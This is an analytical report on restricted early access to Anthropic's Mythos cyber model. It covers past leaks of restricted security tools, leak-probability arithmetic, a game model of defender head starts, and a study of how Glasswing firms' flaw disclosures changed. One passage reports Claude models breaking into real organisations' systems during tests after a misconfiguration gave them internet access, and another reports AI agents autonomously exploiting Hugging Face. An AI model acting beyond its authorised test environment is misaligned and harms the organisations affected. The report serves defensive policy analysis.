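In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and within days programmers had the smallest model running on a laptop. Two US senators warned Meta that criminals could use the models for fraud, harassment and malware.

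No major attack is publicly known to have depended on the leaked weights, and that July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for commercial use. But LLaMA could do little for a hacker by today's standards, so its mild aftermath is weak evidence of what would follow a leak of Mythos's weights. The leak is better evidence of how quickly a restriction can fail, since Meta's lasted a week. Meta had vetted applicants, but it gave each of them a file they could copy.

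Since 2008, Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security vendors about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that they can prepare their antivirus and firewall products. The programme ran for more than three years before its first confirmed leak. In March 2012, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in the remote-desktop feature of Windows, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written for his confidential report. Microsoft removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. The code could crash a computer but not take control of it, and the mass attack many people feared did not happen.

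Microsoft later investigated whether information had leaked from MAPP before two far more damaging hacking campaigns. In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of Exchange email servers, and the attacks increased sharply in the days after Microsoft notified its partners and before it released the patch. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after Microsoft had notified its partners and a day before it released the first patches. They eventually broke into hundreds of organisations.

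Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak in either case, and there are other explanations. Some of the Exchange attackers were already using the flaws in January, well before the partners knew of them, and the first SharePoint patches were incomplete. Nevertheless, in 2025 Microsoft stopped giving demonstration attack code to partners in countries, including China, whose laws require companies to report flaws to the government. Those partners now get a written description when the patch comes out. A partner that obeys such a law may pass on a warning without anyone in the company meaning harm, so checking the company's honesty would not reveal the problem.

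Red teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, to control the computers they have broken into, as a real attacker would. Its maker, now called Fortra, vets buyers, but each buyer receives a copy. In 2022 Google counted 34 cracked versions in circulation, which run without a valid licence, the oldest from a release of about 2012. Most were at least one version behind the current product, so vetting gave legitimate customers a slight lead over criminals for a decade. That lead did little good because an old version was enough for most break-ins.

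The damage was the worst in this record. Criminals used cracked copies to deploy ransomware that Microsoft linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Conti, a ransomware gang, also wanted a genuine licence. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported from the gang's leaked chat logs that it had budgeted about $60,000, half of it to pay a legitimate company to buy the licence for them. A vendor that checked this buyer's registration and history would have found a real business.

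Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the US defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced the following February to more than seven years in prison. The US Justice Department put his employer's loss at $35 million. The harm to the people whose devices the buyers attacked is harder to establish, partly because a good exploit leaves few traces.

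Trenchant presumably screened its managers more closely than any AI company can screen its customers' employees. Williams also had authority over the people who might have caught him. According to prosecutors, when the company learned of a leak, it put him in charge of the internal inquiry.

### What a developer can undo

A developer can quickly withdraw some users' access to a hosted model without cutting off others. During the export-control dispute in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that early testers such as Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview. The developer could also cut off a thief this way if it knew which account to close.

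Closing an account does not take back what the user has already learned. An intruder with two weeks of access and a budget like that of Anthropic's OpenBSD tests might find a number of previously unknown flaws and still know them after losing access to the model. If the developer is slow to notice unauthorized use, it can therefore lead to a leak of information as well.

Copies also become less useful, though at different rates. An exploit stops working on each machine whose owner installs the patch, so L3Harris or its government customers could limit the damage from a stolen exploit by warning the maker of the affected software, but they would lose the exploit too. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike still works but is hard to update, and antivirus firms learn to recognise it. Stolen model weights keep all their abilities and become less useful only as defenders fix the flaws the model can find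 or as better models become available to everyone.

Cobalt Strike is a partial exception to the rule that nobody can control a tool once it has been copied. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an information-sharing group for healthcare, won a US court order that let them disrupt servers running cracked copies. The next year, police forces working with Europol flagged 690 internet addresses and got 593 of them taken offline. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

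That success came after years of attacks on hospitals, and it depended on investigators being able to find the control servers that computers infected through Cobalt Strike report to. Someone running a stolen AI model on private hardware to search source code for flaws would not need to contact anybody.

### The arithmetic of group size

Suppose each member of a programme has the same chance, *p*, of leaking the tool within a year, and one member's leak does not affect the chance of another's. The chance that a given member does not leak the tool is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the *n* members leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

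If *p* is 0.5%, a programme of 50 members, roughly Glasswing's size at the start, has a 22% chance of at least one leak in a year. The chance passes 50% at 139 members and reaches 63% at 200, the approximate total after the June expansion according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The 0.5% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the results depend heavily on it.

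| Yearly chance that one member leaks | 50 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% |

A restriction does not need to hold for a full year if substitutes will arrive sooner. At the yearly rate of 0.5% per member, the chance of a leak within six months is 12% with 50 members and 39% with 200.

The risk of a leak also depends on how many people have access. If an organisation gives the tool to 100 employees and all of its risk comes from them, a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak works out to only about one in 20,000 per employee. Limiting users per organisation can therefore reduce the risk about as much as limiting the number of organisations.

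Members that share contractors don't leak independently. If all 200 members used the same supplier, and each member's 0.5% annual chance of a leak came entirely from that supplier's weaknesses, the chance of any leak in a year would be 0.5% instead of 63%, but a single failure would expose all 200 accounts. For a given rate per member, the simple formula therefore overestimates how often leaks happen and underestimates their size.

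A developer's contractor adds a risk that does not depend on the number of members. If the contractor has a 5% yearly chance of leaking, the total risk rises from 22% to 26% for 50 members and from 63% to 65% for 200. Cutting the membership to ten would still leave a risk of almost 10%, about half of it from the contractor. The known Mythos leak came through a contractor, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by choosing fewer partners.

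One firm's mistake can also cause several failures. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These were not leaks, because no unapproved person gained access to a model. But the same outside partner had built all four tests, so counting the incidents as independent failures would give a misleading rate.

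Politicians have treated the size of the group as a policy question. A letter published by the office of US Rep. Latta cites the reported unauthorised use of Mythos and calls for clear, consistent criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access. It also mentions reports that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations. The formula supports some caution, since going from 50 members to 200 almost triples the chance of a leak. But the expansion also brought in power companies and hospitals that needed protection. Accepting the added risk is easier to defend when a leak would give someone temporary use of a monitored model than when each new member would receive a copy.

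### Leaks that nobody notices

Any estimate of *p* has to rely on discovered leaks, and several of the leaks above were discovered by chance or after a long delay.

| Case | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Someone posted a public link | None |
| MAPP, 2012 | The researcher recognised his own data in the attack code | Days |
| Mythos Preview | A source told Bloomberg | Two weeks |
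| Exploit sales by Williams | His employer and the FBI investigated | Years |
| Suspected MAPP leaks, 2021 and 2025 | Microsoft looked into the timing of attacks | No leak publicly confirmed |

The leakers in the first three cases either wanted an audience or left recognisable material in public. Williams wanted money and secrecy, and he kept selling for about three years. A spy agency with access to Mythos would behave more like Williams than like the forum group, so the public record probably underrepresents the leaks that matter most.

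Good records help developers discover incidents, but do not guarantee that they will. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and reported three of the break-ins described above. In August, while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth incident in records the search had missed. That incident dated from January, so Anthropic had held the records for about seven months before discovering it. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident of similar severity. If a thief ran a stolen copy of a model, Anthropic would have no records of its use to search.

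If investigators discover only one leak in four, an observed yearly rate of 0.5% per member implies a true rate of 2%, and the chance of at least one leak a year in a programme of 200 members rises from 63% to 98%. A clean record is only modest reassurance. Two hundred members that go six months without a leak provide 100 member-years of evidence, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly rate of up to 3% per member, assuming the developer would have noticed every leak.

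MAPP has run long enough to allow a rough estimate of how often members leak. Press reports in 2021 put its membership at about 80 companies. If it had that many throughout its first 17 years, it accumulated about 1,360 member-years. One confirmed leak gives a yearly rate of 0.07% per member, and adding the two suspected leaks raises it to 0.22%. For a programme of 200 members, those rates imply a yearly chance of at least one leak of about 14% or 36%. However, MAPP members received short-lived warnings about particular flaws, and a thief would have much more reason to steal a general tool for finding flaws.

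## When a head start helps defenders

A head start can end early if the tool leaks or a substitute appears. How much defenders lose depends on what they would have done with the remaining time, and on whether fixing more flaws would have left attackers with fewer ways in.

### The race over one flaw

After finding a flaw, a defender must still write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only an exploit, and can build one by studying the published patch.

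Defenders now spend most of their time on the steps after finding a flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. Chrome's developers were faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026. Installation adds more time. In companies, a patch for software on employees' computers can take over six months to reach 90% of them.

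Attackers can move much faster. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median listing came two to five days after publication, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of publication. The sample contains only flaws that attackers chose to use, so it doesn't show how fast they usually move. None of these delays changed noticeably in 2026, although Mythos Preview had turned public browser patches into exploits within hours in a demonstration.

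A better tool for finding flaws is therefore not enough by itself to keep defenders ahead of attackers. If a software maker takes 100 days to ship a fix and users take another 60 to install it, a flaw found on the first day of a head start stays open for more than five months.

### A game with three players

*The Oracle's Gambit*, the July 2026 paper by Landolt and colleagues, models this race as a game. An AI lab with a new model moves first, choosing how many weeks only defenders will have it. Zero weeks means a public release. The lab can also keep the model from both sides, which the paper calls an embargo. A defender and an attacker then each take one action a week for 48 weeks, competing over up to three flaws.

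Whether an action succeeds depends partly on the AI model the player has. Five rates describe each model.

| Chance of success in one week | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Writing an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Working backwards from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 29% | 37% |

Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week, and each attack does one unit of damage if no machine has the patch. After the patch ships, the share of exposed machines falls steadily to zero over nine weeks, so an attack three weeks after shipping does about two-thirds of a unit.

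Landolt and colleagues start from the final week and work backwards to find the best play for each side. This gives the damage the defender can expect under each release plan. The lab then chooses the plan with the highest payoff:

*U* = *u* − *cL*

Here *u* is the defender's welfare, which is the expected damage written as a negative number, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. *L* is the number of weeks the lab keeps the model from attackers. A longer window can reduce the damage, but each week costs the lab *c*.

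Nobody has measured the five rates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates in each role from benchmark results and the AI models' published test reports. This is a reasonable way to get numbers where none exist, but the estimates are still guesses about how a benchmark score translates into a week of real work. They may also share the same errors because they all came from one language model.

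### Why the same model can leave defenders no better off

On average, a step takes one week divided by its weekly chance of success. Adding up these times for each side's steps gives the average time that side needs for a single flaw.

| AI models in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
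| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Moving both sides from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saves the defender three weeks and the attacker more than four. Users take nine weeks to install the patch, whichever AI model wrote it. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. In the full game with two flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and raises the defender's welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

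If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare improves to −9.47. An embargo cannot produce this gain because it leaves both sides with the older model.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps, but the success rates they estimate for each step also matter. With GPT-4o, the defender finishes first on average despite the extra steps. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises 6.5-fold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rise only a little over threefold. If patching had improved as much as exploit-writing, the two sides would finish at about the same time. The claim that a shared model does not help defenders therefore depends on AI continuing to improve exploit-writing more than patching.

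The rates for testing and writing patches affect the damage more than the other three rates do, so a tool that tests patches faster could help defenders more than one that finds more flaws. Faster installation also helps. If every user installed patches within about two weeks, attackers in the game would stop reverse-engineering them.

### The 168-day window

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the lab does best by giving defenders the new model 24 weeks early. Compared with immediate public release, this lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, roughly the damage from three and a half weekly attacks on a program with no patch.

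Landolt and colleagues also tested how much this result depends on their estimates. For each of four steps between successive AI models, they drew new rates at random 150 times, using the disagreement among the five experts to set the spread. Early release to defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, and most often for the step to Mythos Preview. Every draw used the same rules of play, so these percentages don't measure the probability that a head start works.

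The best length for the window is much less certain than the case for having one. The random draws involved one flaw instead of two, and the median best window for the Mythos step was only 12 weeks. Real defenders face far more than two flaws. People outside a lab also don't know how much it loses from a week's delay, so Landolt and colleagues picked a value from the range in which a window of intermediate length is best. A lab with more to lose from waiting would pick a shorter window, even if the public would benefit from a longer one.

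Installation may also be slower than it is in the game. The nine weeks come from an industry average of 63 days to deal with a flaw, but in the game every machine has the patch by then. If a roll-out is steady and ends after nine weeks, the average time to patch is only four and a half weeks.

### What real defenders cannot see or control

The defender in the game always knows how much progress the attacker has made on each flaw, and can choose which patch to finish first and when to ship it. Real defenders seldom learn that someone else has found a flaw until an attack begins. Landolt and colleagues accept that the game overstates what defenders can do, but argue that early release would still be the right choice because its benefit comes from the gap in capability. That is plausible, but the benefit could be smaller than they calculate, because a defender who can't see what attackers are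 doing will spend part of the head start on flaws that no attacker was pursuing.

The game also has a single defender who does everything from finding the flaw to shipping the patch. In practice, a security firm may find a flaw, a volunteer may write the patch, and a hospital may install it months later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organisations that adopt new defences slowly and can fall further behind even while the best-equipped defenders improve.

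Defenders can lose much of a head start waiting for one another to act. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes also differ in other ways, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. Users add further delay. According to Verizon figures cited in the same paper, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

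Many attacks would still be possible after a perfect patching campaign. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), about 31% of breaches start with a software flaw. Finding flaws early does little to stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

### How leaks and substitutes shorten the window

The attacker in the game stays one generation behind until the window closes. Real attackers may get a leaked tool or a substitute sooner. Suppose that one or the other ends the head start at a constant combined rate of λ per month. The chance that the head start is still running after *t* months is e^(−λ*t*). Adding up these chances over a planned window of *W* months gives the expected length:

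(1 − e^(−λ*W*)) / λ

The 168-day window is about 5.5 months long.

| Combined rate per month | Expected length of a 5.5-month window | Chance that it lasts to the end | Expected length of an 11-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 months | 100% | 11 months |
| 0.1 | 4.2 months | 58% | 6.7 months |
| 0.3 | 2.7 months | 19% | 3.2 months |

At the higher rate, doubling the planned window adds only about two weeks, because attackers need 3.3 months on average no matter how long the lab plans to wait. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview takes ten weeks to ship a patch and users take another nine to install it, for a total of about 4.4 months. A head start of 4.2 months nearly covers this, but one of 2.7 months leaves little time for installation after the patch ships. Defenders who expect the shorter head start should therefore begin with software they can update themselves.

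The formula can also show which risk is more worth reducing. In a programme of 200 members, each with the illustrative 0.5% yearly chance of a leak from "How restricted tools have leaked", leaks contribute about 0.08 per month. If attackers need five months on average to find a substitute, that adds another 0.2 per month, and the expected length of the head start is 2.8 months. Halving the leak rate would add about eight days. Halving the rate at which substitutes arrive would add about three weeks, but a developer has little control over its rivals.

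A constant rate is a crude assumption because a rival needs time to build a substitute. The risk is low at first and rises sharply when someone publishes a capable open-weight model, so the formula can overstate the risk in the early months. It also counts a leak to a few hobbyists as the end of the head start, although most attackers would still lack the tool. A restriction delays some attackers longer than others, so a funder should use a separate rate for each group it worries about.

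### Why AI might still favour attackers

Even a head start that lasts as planned might not outweigh other advantages that AI gives attackers. Withers (2025) examines this possibility in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it can watch large networks continuously and respond at machine speed. He gives the case for an attacker advantage more space because the consequences would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is better.

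His first concern is the cost of running AI models. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run again, so a defender could use them everywhere. Frontier models perform better the longer they run, which makes a thorough search expensive. Anthropic's OpenBSD tests cost just under $20,000. At that price, a company with 500 programs would pay about $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just one for $20,000.

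This problem seems manageable. Withers himself reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. Defenders can also share the cost, since one search of an open-source program leads to patches for everyone who uses it. Funding helps more here than early access does. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered Glasswing members would pay for 5,000 searches at the OpenBSD price.

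Withers also worries about AI that can carry out a whole attack, from choosing a target to doing the damage. The most sophisticated attacks have often required months of human work, which has protected many badly secured organisations. Such AI was still speculative when he wrote in September 2025. Lbath and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found and exploited unknown flaws without human direction. If attacks come to need this little human work, organisations that were not worth a hacker's time will need their patches sooner.

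Unreliable AI is a third advantage for attackers, who can try again when a tool fails. A defender who installs a faulty patch may shut down its own business, as happened to many companies after a defective CrowdStrike update in July 2024. Withers expects attackers to exploit new patches ever faster, pushing defenders to install them automatically and accept that risk. The risk may be shrinking, though. Lbath and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for its partners, which had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes.

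This means a head start could reduce harm while attackers still gain overall. That is not a reason to oppose one, and Withers suggests releasing powerful tools in phases so that developers can repair critical software first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, so listing advantages cannot settle which side it favours overall.

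### Whether defenders can use up the flaws

A head start has a more lasting effect if defenders can find most of the flaws that attackers would later use. Security researchers describe this as a question of whether flaws are sparse or plentiful, because a patch noticeably reduces attackers' options only if there are few other flaws they could use instead.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that are equally easy to find. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share *d*. Attackers are then left with 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws. That is 9 flaws when both sides find 10%, 25 when both find 50%, and 9 again when both find 90%. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes a similar result from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who modelled what happens as both sides invest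 more.

With a head start, defenders can get through the dangerous middle stage before attackers reach it. If there are 100 flaws and defenders have fixed 90% of them by the time attackers can find 50%, 5 usable flaws remain, compared with 45 if defenders have fixed 10%.

Studies of rediscovery, when two parties independently find the same flaw, give some idea of how thoroughly people have searched for flaws. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment counted Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, examined 207 flaws and exploits from a private group's collection. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption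 library OpenSSL.

| Study | Share of flaws that someone else also found |
|---|---|
| Ozment | Just under 8% |
| Ablon | 0.87% within 90 days, 5.7% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Bug hunters who compete for the same rewards will often report the same flaw, whereas Ablon counted a private flaw as rediscovered only when it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon's method can't show how often a hostile intelligence agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Herr and colleagues also corrected their first version, which had counted some automatic reports and repeat reports from the same person as rediscoveries.

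If all flaws were equally easy to find, a rediscovery rate of 13% would suggest that other searchers had found about 13% of all flaws. The real share is probably lower, because people tend to find the same easy flaws. By this rough measure, software in 2017 was still at the stage where more searching by both sides helped attackers.

Ablon notes two possible explanations for low rediscovery. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one gives little protection. Or they may be so hard to find that a defender has years to fix each one. High rediscovery makes a patch more valuable, because the patch removes a flaw that somebody else would have found, but it also leaves defenders less time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so a software maker that takes 100 days to fix a flaw would usually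 be too late to prevent them.

AI could raise these rates, because many people can now search the same code with similar models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested this with six flaws linked to Mythos. It gave three AI models the files containing the flaws and three attempts at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded, five by GPT-5.5, one by a Claude model and none by Kimi K2. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists appears to belong to Opus 4 from May 2025, so a newer model might have done better.

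These results suggest that defenders with Mythos could find flaws that other models of the time would usually miss. They are less reassuring about attackers who can make many attempts, because a model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each try has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 independent tries. AI-assisted searchers also sometimes find the same flaw, as Calif and OpenAI did with a PHP flaw they both reported on the same day in August.

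It is also unclear whether stronger AI models find everything weaker ones can. Withers raises the question because human researchers often find flaws that better colleagues have missed. If AI models vary in the same way, attackers with older models will still have flaws to exploit after defenders have searched with the newest one. A funder could have a project test this by running several models on the same code and comparing what each misses.

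There is little evidence that flaws are running out. Earlier research found that flaws in OpenBSD declined after years of audits, though Ozment later concluded that the decline had started later and been slower than he first thought. The number of newly published flaws more than doubled from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. One would expect such a surge early in a thorough search, whether the total number of flaws is large or small. If flaws are sparse, each search should eventually find fewer.

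A head start can help defenders even if they find and fix only the flaws that attackers will be able to find with their next tools, and the restricted model is a good guide to which flaws those are. Defenders can also use the time to remove whole classes of flaw, which works even if individual flaws are plentiful. As Google moved Android towards programming languages that prevent memory errors, the share of Android's flaws caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Work on that scale takes years, so defenders with a lead of a few months would have to begin with the most exposed code.

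## What happened when selected firms got Mythos first

Project Glasswing gave its first members a head start of several months, and public records of software flaws show part of what they did with it. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used these records to compare firms with and without Mythos Preview. He looked at how many flaws the firms disclosed, how quickly vendors fixed them and how often attackers exploited them.

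### The firms and the method

The 13 firms with access are IBM, which joined in May 2026, and Glasswing's 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic. Anthropic chose the partners because so many other organisations depend on their software. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effect of Mythos with the effects of anything else that changed at large American technology companies that spring.

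Mosk needed a comparison group of firms that made similar products but could not get the model. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, seven months before the launch, so Mosk mainly used 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic bars Russian firms too, but the nine in the sample disclosed only ten flaws in a year, and adding them barely changes the result.

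The second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They could use the same public AI models as the Glasswing firms and did not face China's disclosure rules. Some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted on 2 June, so this comparison stops at the end of May, less than two months after the launch.

The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, takes the change at firms with access and subtracts the change at firms without it:

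log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

*N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than Tenda, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. β is the estimated effect of access after these adjustments. The estimate is valid if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate without Glasswing.

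### How far ahead Mythos was

The test also requires that firms without Mythos had weaker tools. ExploitBench, a benchmark in which AI models try to write working exploits, measures the share of attack goals each model reached.

| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards, but not Chinese firms | 40.7% |
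| Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards, but not Chinese firms | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, including Chinese firms | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, including Chinese firms | 21.4% |

All of these scores come from Mosk except Kimi K3's, which comes from CAISI. The two Chinese models came out during the study, so the comparison firms' tools were improving too.

Mythos also improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the April version as a step up over earlier models, especially in attacks with many steps. That version completed the 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version completed it in six of ten. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

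Mythos probably gave the selected firms a smaller advantage in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was competitive at some detection tasks but not at writing exploits. A firm can disclose a flaw without writing an exploit for it, so the ExploitBench scores probably exaggerate the disadvantage of firms without Mythos.

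### Disclosures more than doubled

Mosk estimated that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms in the six months after the launch. For a typical Glasswing firm, which had disclosed 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month. The uncertainty is large because only 13 firms had access, and the 95% range is about 46% to 229%.

| What the estimate covers | Change in monthly disclosures |
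|---|---|
| All flaws, compared with Chinese firms | +119% |
| High-impact flaws only | +151% |
| Flaws that attackers can exploit remotely without a password | +111% |
| All flaws, allowing for Glasswing firms' existing growth | +99% |
| All flaws, with a separate effect for Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| All flaws, compared with large non-Chinese firms, to May | +40% |
| A pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

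A firm reserves an identification number for a flaw once it has confirmed the flaw. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports. The increase also included flaws that are hard for automatic tools to confirm, such as missing permission checks.

Chinese firms lacked Anthropic's public models as well as Mythos, so the estimated effect of Mythos may include gains from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Allowing for a separate jump from that month nearly halves the estimate. This correction may go too far, because it attributes March's gains to Opus even though Glasswing's launch partners were already using Mythos that month.

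People without Mythos also found many of the extra flaws. Before getting access, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff, and afterwards it published 32. This is the best evidence that Mythos helped, because those staff could use it. But reports from outside the firm tripled, from 18 a month to 54, and most of the increase came from people and teams with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other Glasswing members, but reports from unaffiliated individuals also tripled. Public AI tools may have helped these newcomers search well-known software. If so, the 120% figure overstates what Mythos contributed.

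### Problems with the comparison groups

China has required companies to report flaws to the government within two days since 2021, and restricts what they may share abroad. These rules would bias the result only if they, or their enforcement, had changed around the launch. Mosk found no sign of such a change. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46. But VulDB, a private organisation that issues identification numbers for many flaws in Chinese products, issued 172 in April and only 18 in July. Its output recovered in August, but the dip made the Glasswing firms' lead look larger in the middle of the study.

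This problem does not affect the large non-Chinese firms, but the 40% estimate is imprecise. Its conventional 95% range runs from a 5% fall to a doubling. A second test, designed for small numbers of firms, gives stronger evidence of an increase.

At least one of these firms also seems to have had Mythos already. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, and gave this as an example of its partners' results. Mosk's data show no published flaws from Cloudflare in April or May. Counting a firm with access as one without it could lower or raise the estimate, depending on how much the firm published. Counting disclosures can also miss real improvements, because a company can fix a bug in a service it runs itself without publishing anything.

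Oracle's disclosures are harder to interpret. They rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and then to about 719 from June to September, more than any Glasswing firm. This supports the case that access helps if Oracle had Mythos, but otherwise it shows that firms could achieve a similar increase with public tools.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Independent researchers who sell their findings through bug bounties now had to compete with vendors' own teams using Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given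 month.

This is compatible with the rise in outside reports to Glasswing firms, because most of the additional reports came from newcomers. It also suggests that some of the benefit reached vendors without Mythos. The effect per person is small, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years for researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on that code. Part of the fall may have come from a decline that began in 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had the model.

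### Attackers exploited a smaller share, but not fewer flaws

Mosk found no evidence that the increase in disclosures led to more attacks on users who had not yet installed the patches. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication, also dropped, by roughly 70% when measured against the Chinese firms and 60% against the large non-Chinese ones.

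The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number of attacks doesn't. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If the firms double their disclosures and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves even though the firms have prevented no attacks. Mosk calls this dilution, and the number of exploited flaws did stay at about 6.5 a month. The zero-day share is especially likely to fall this way, because flaws that a firm finds by scanning its code add to the total but are not ones it learned about from an attack.

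The falling share still shows that attackers were not using most of the additional flaws. A public scoring system rated these flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with published exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures, so they did not look harmless. Attackers may have had enough other flaws to use.

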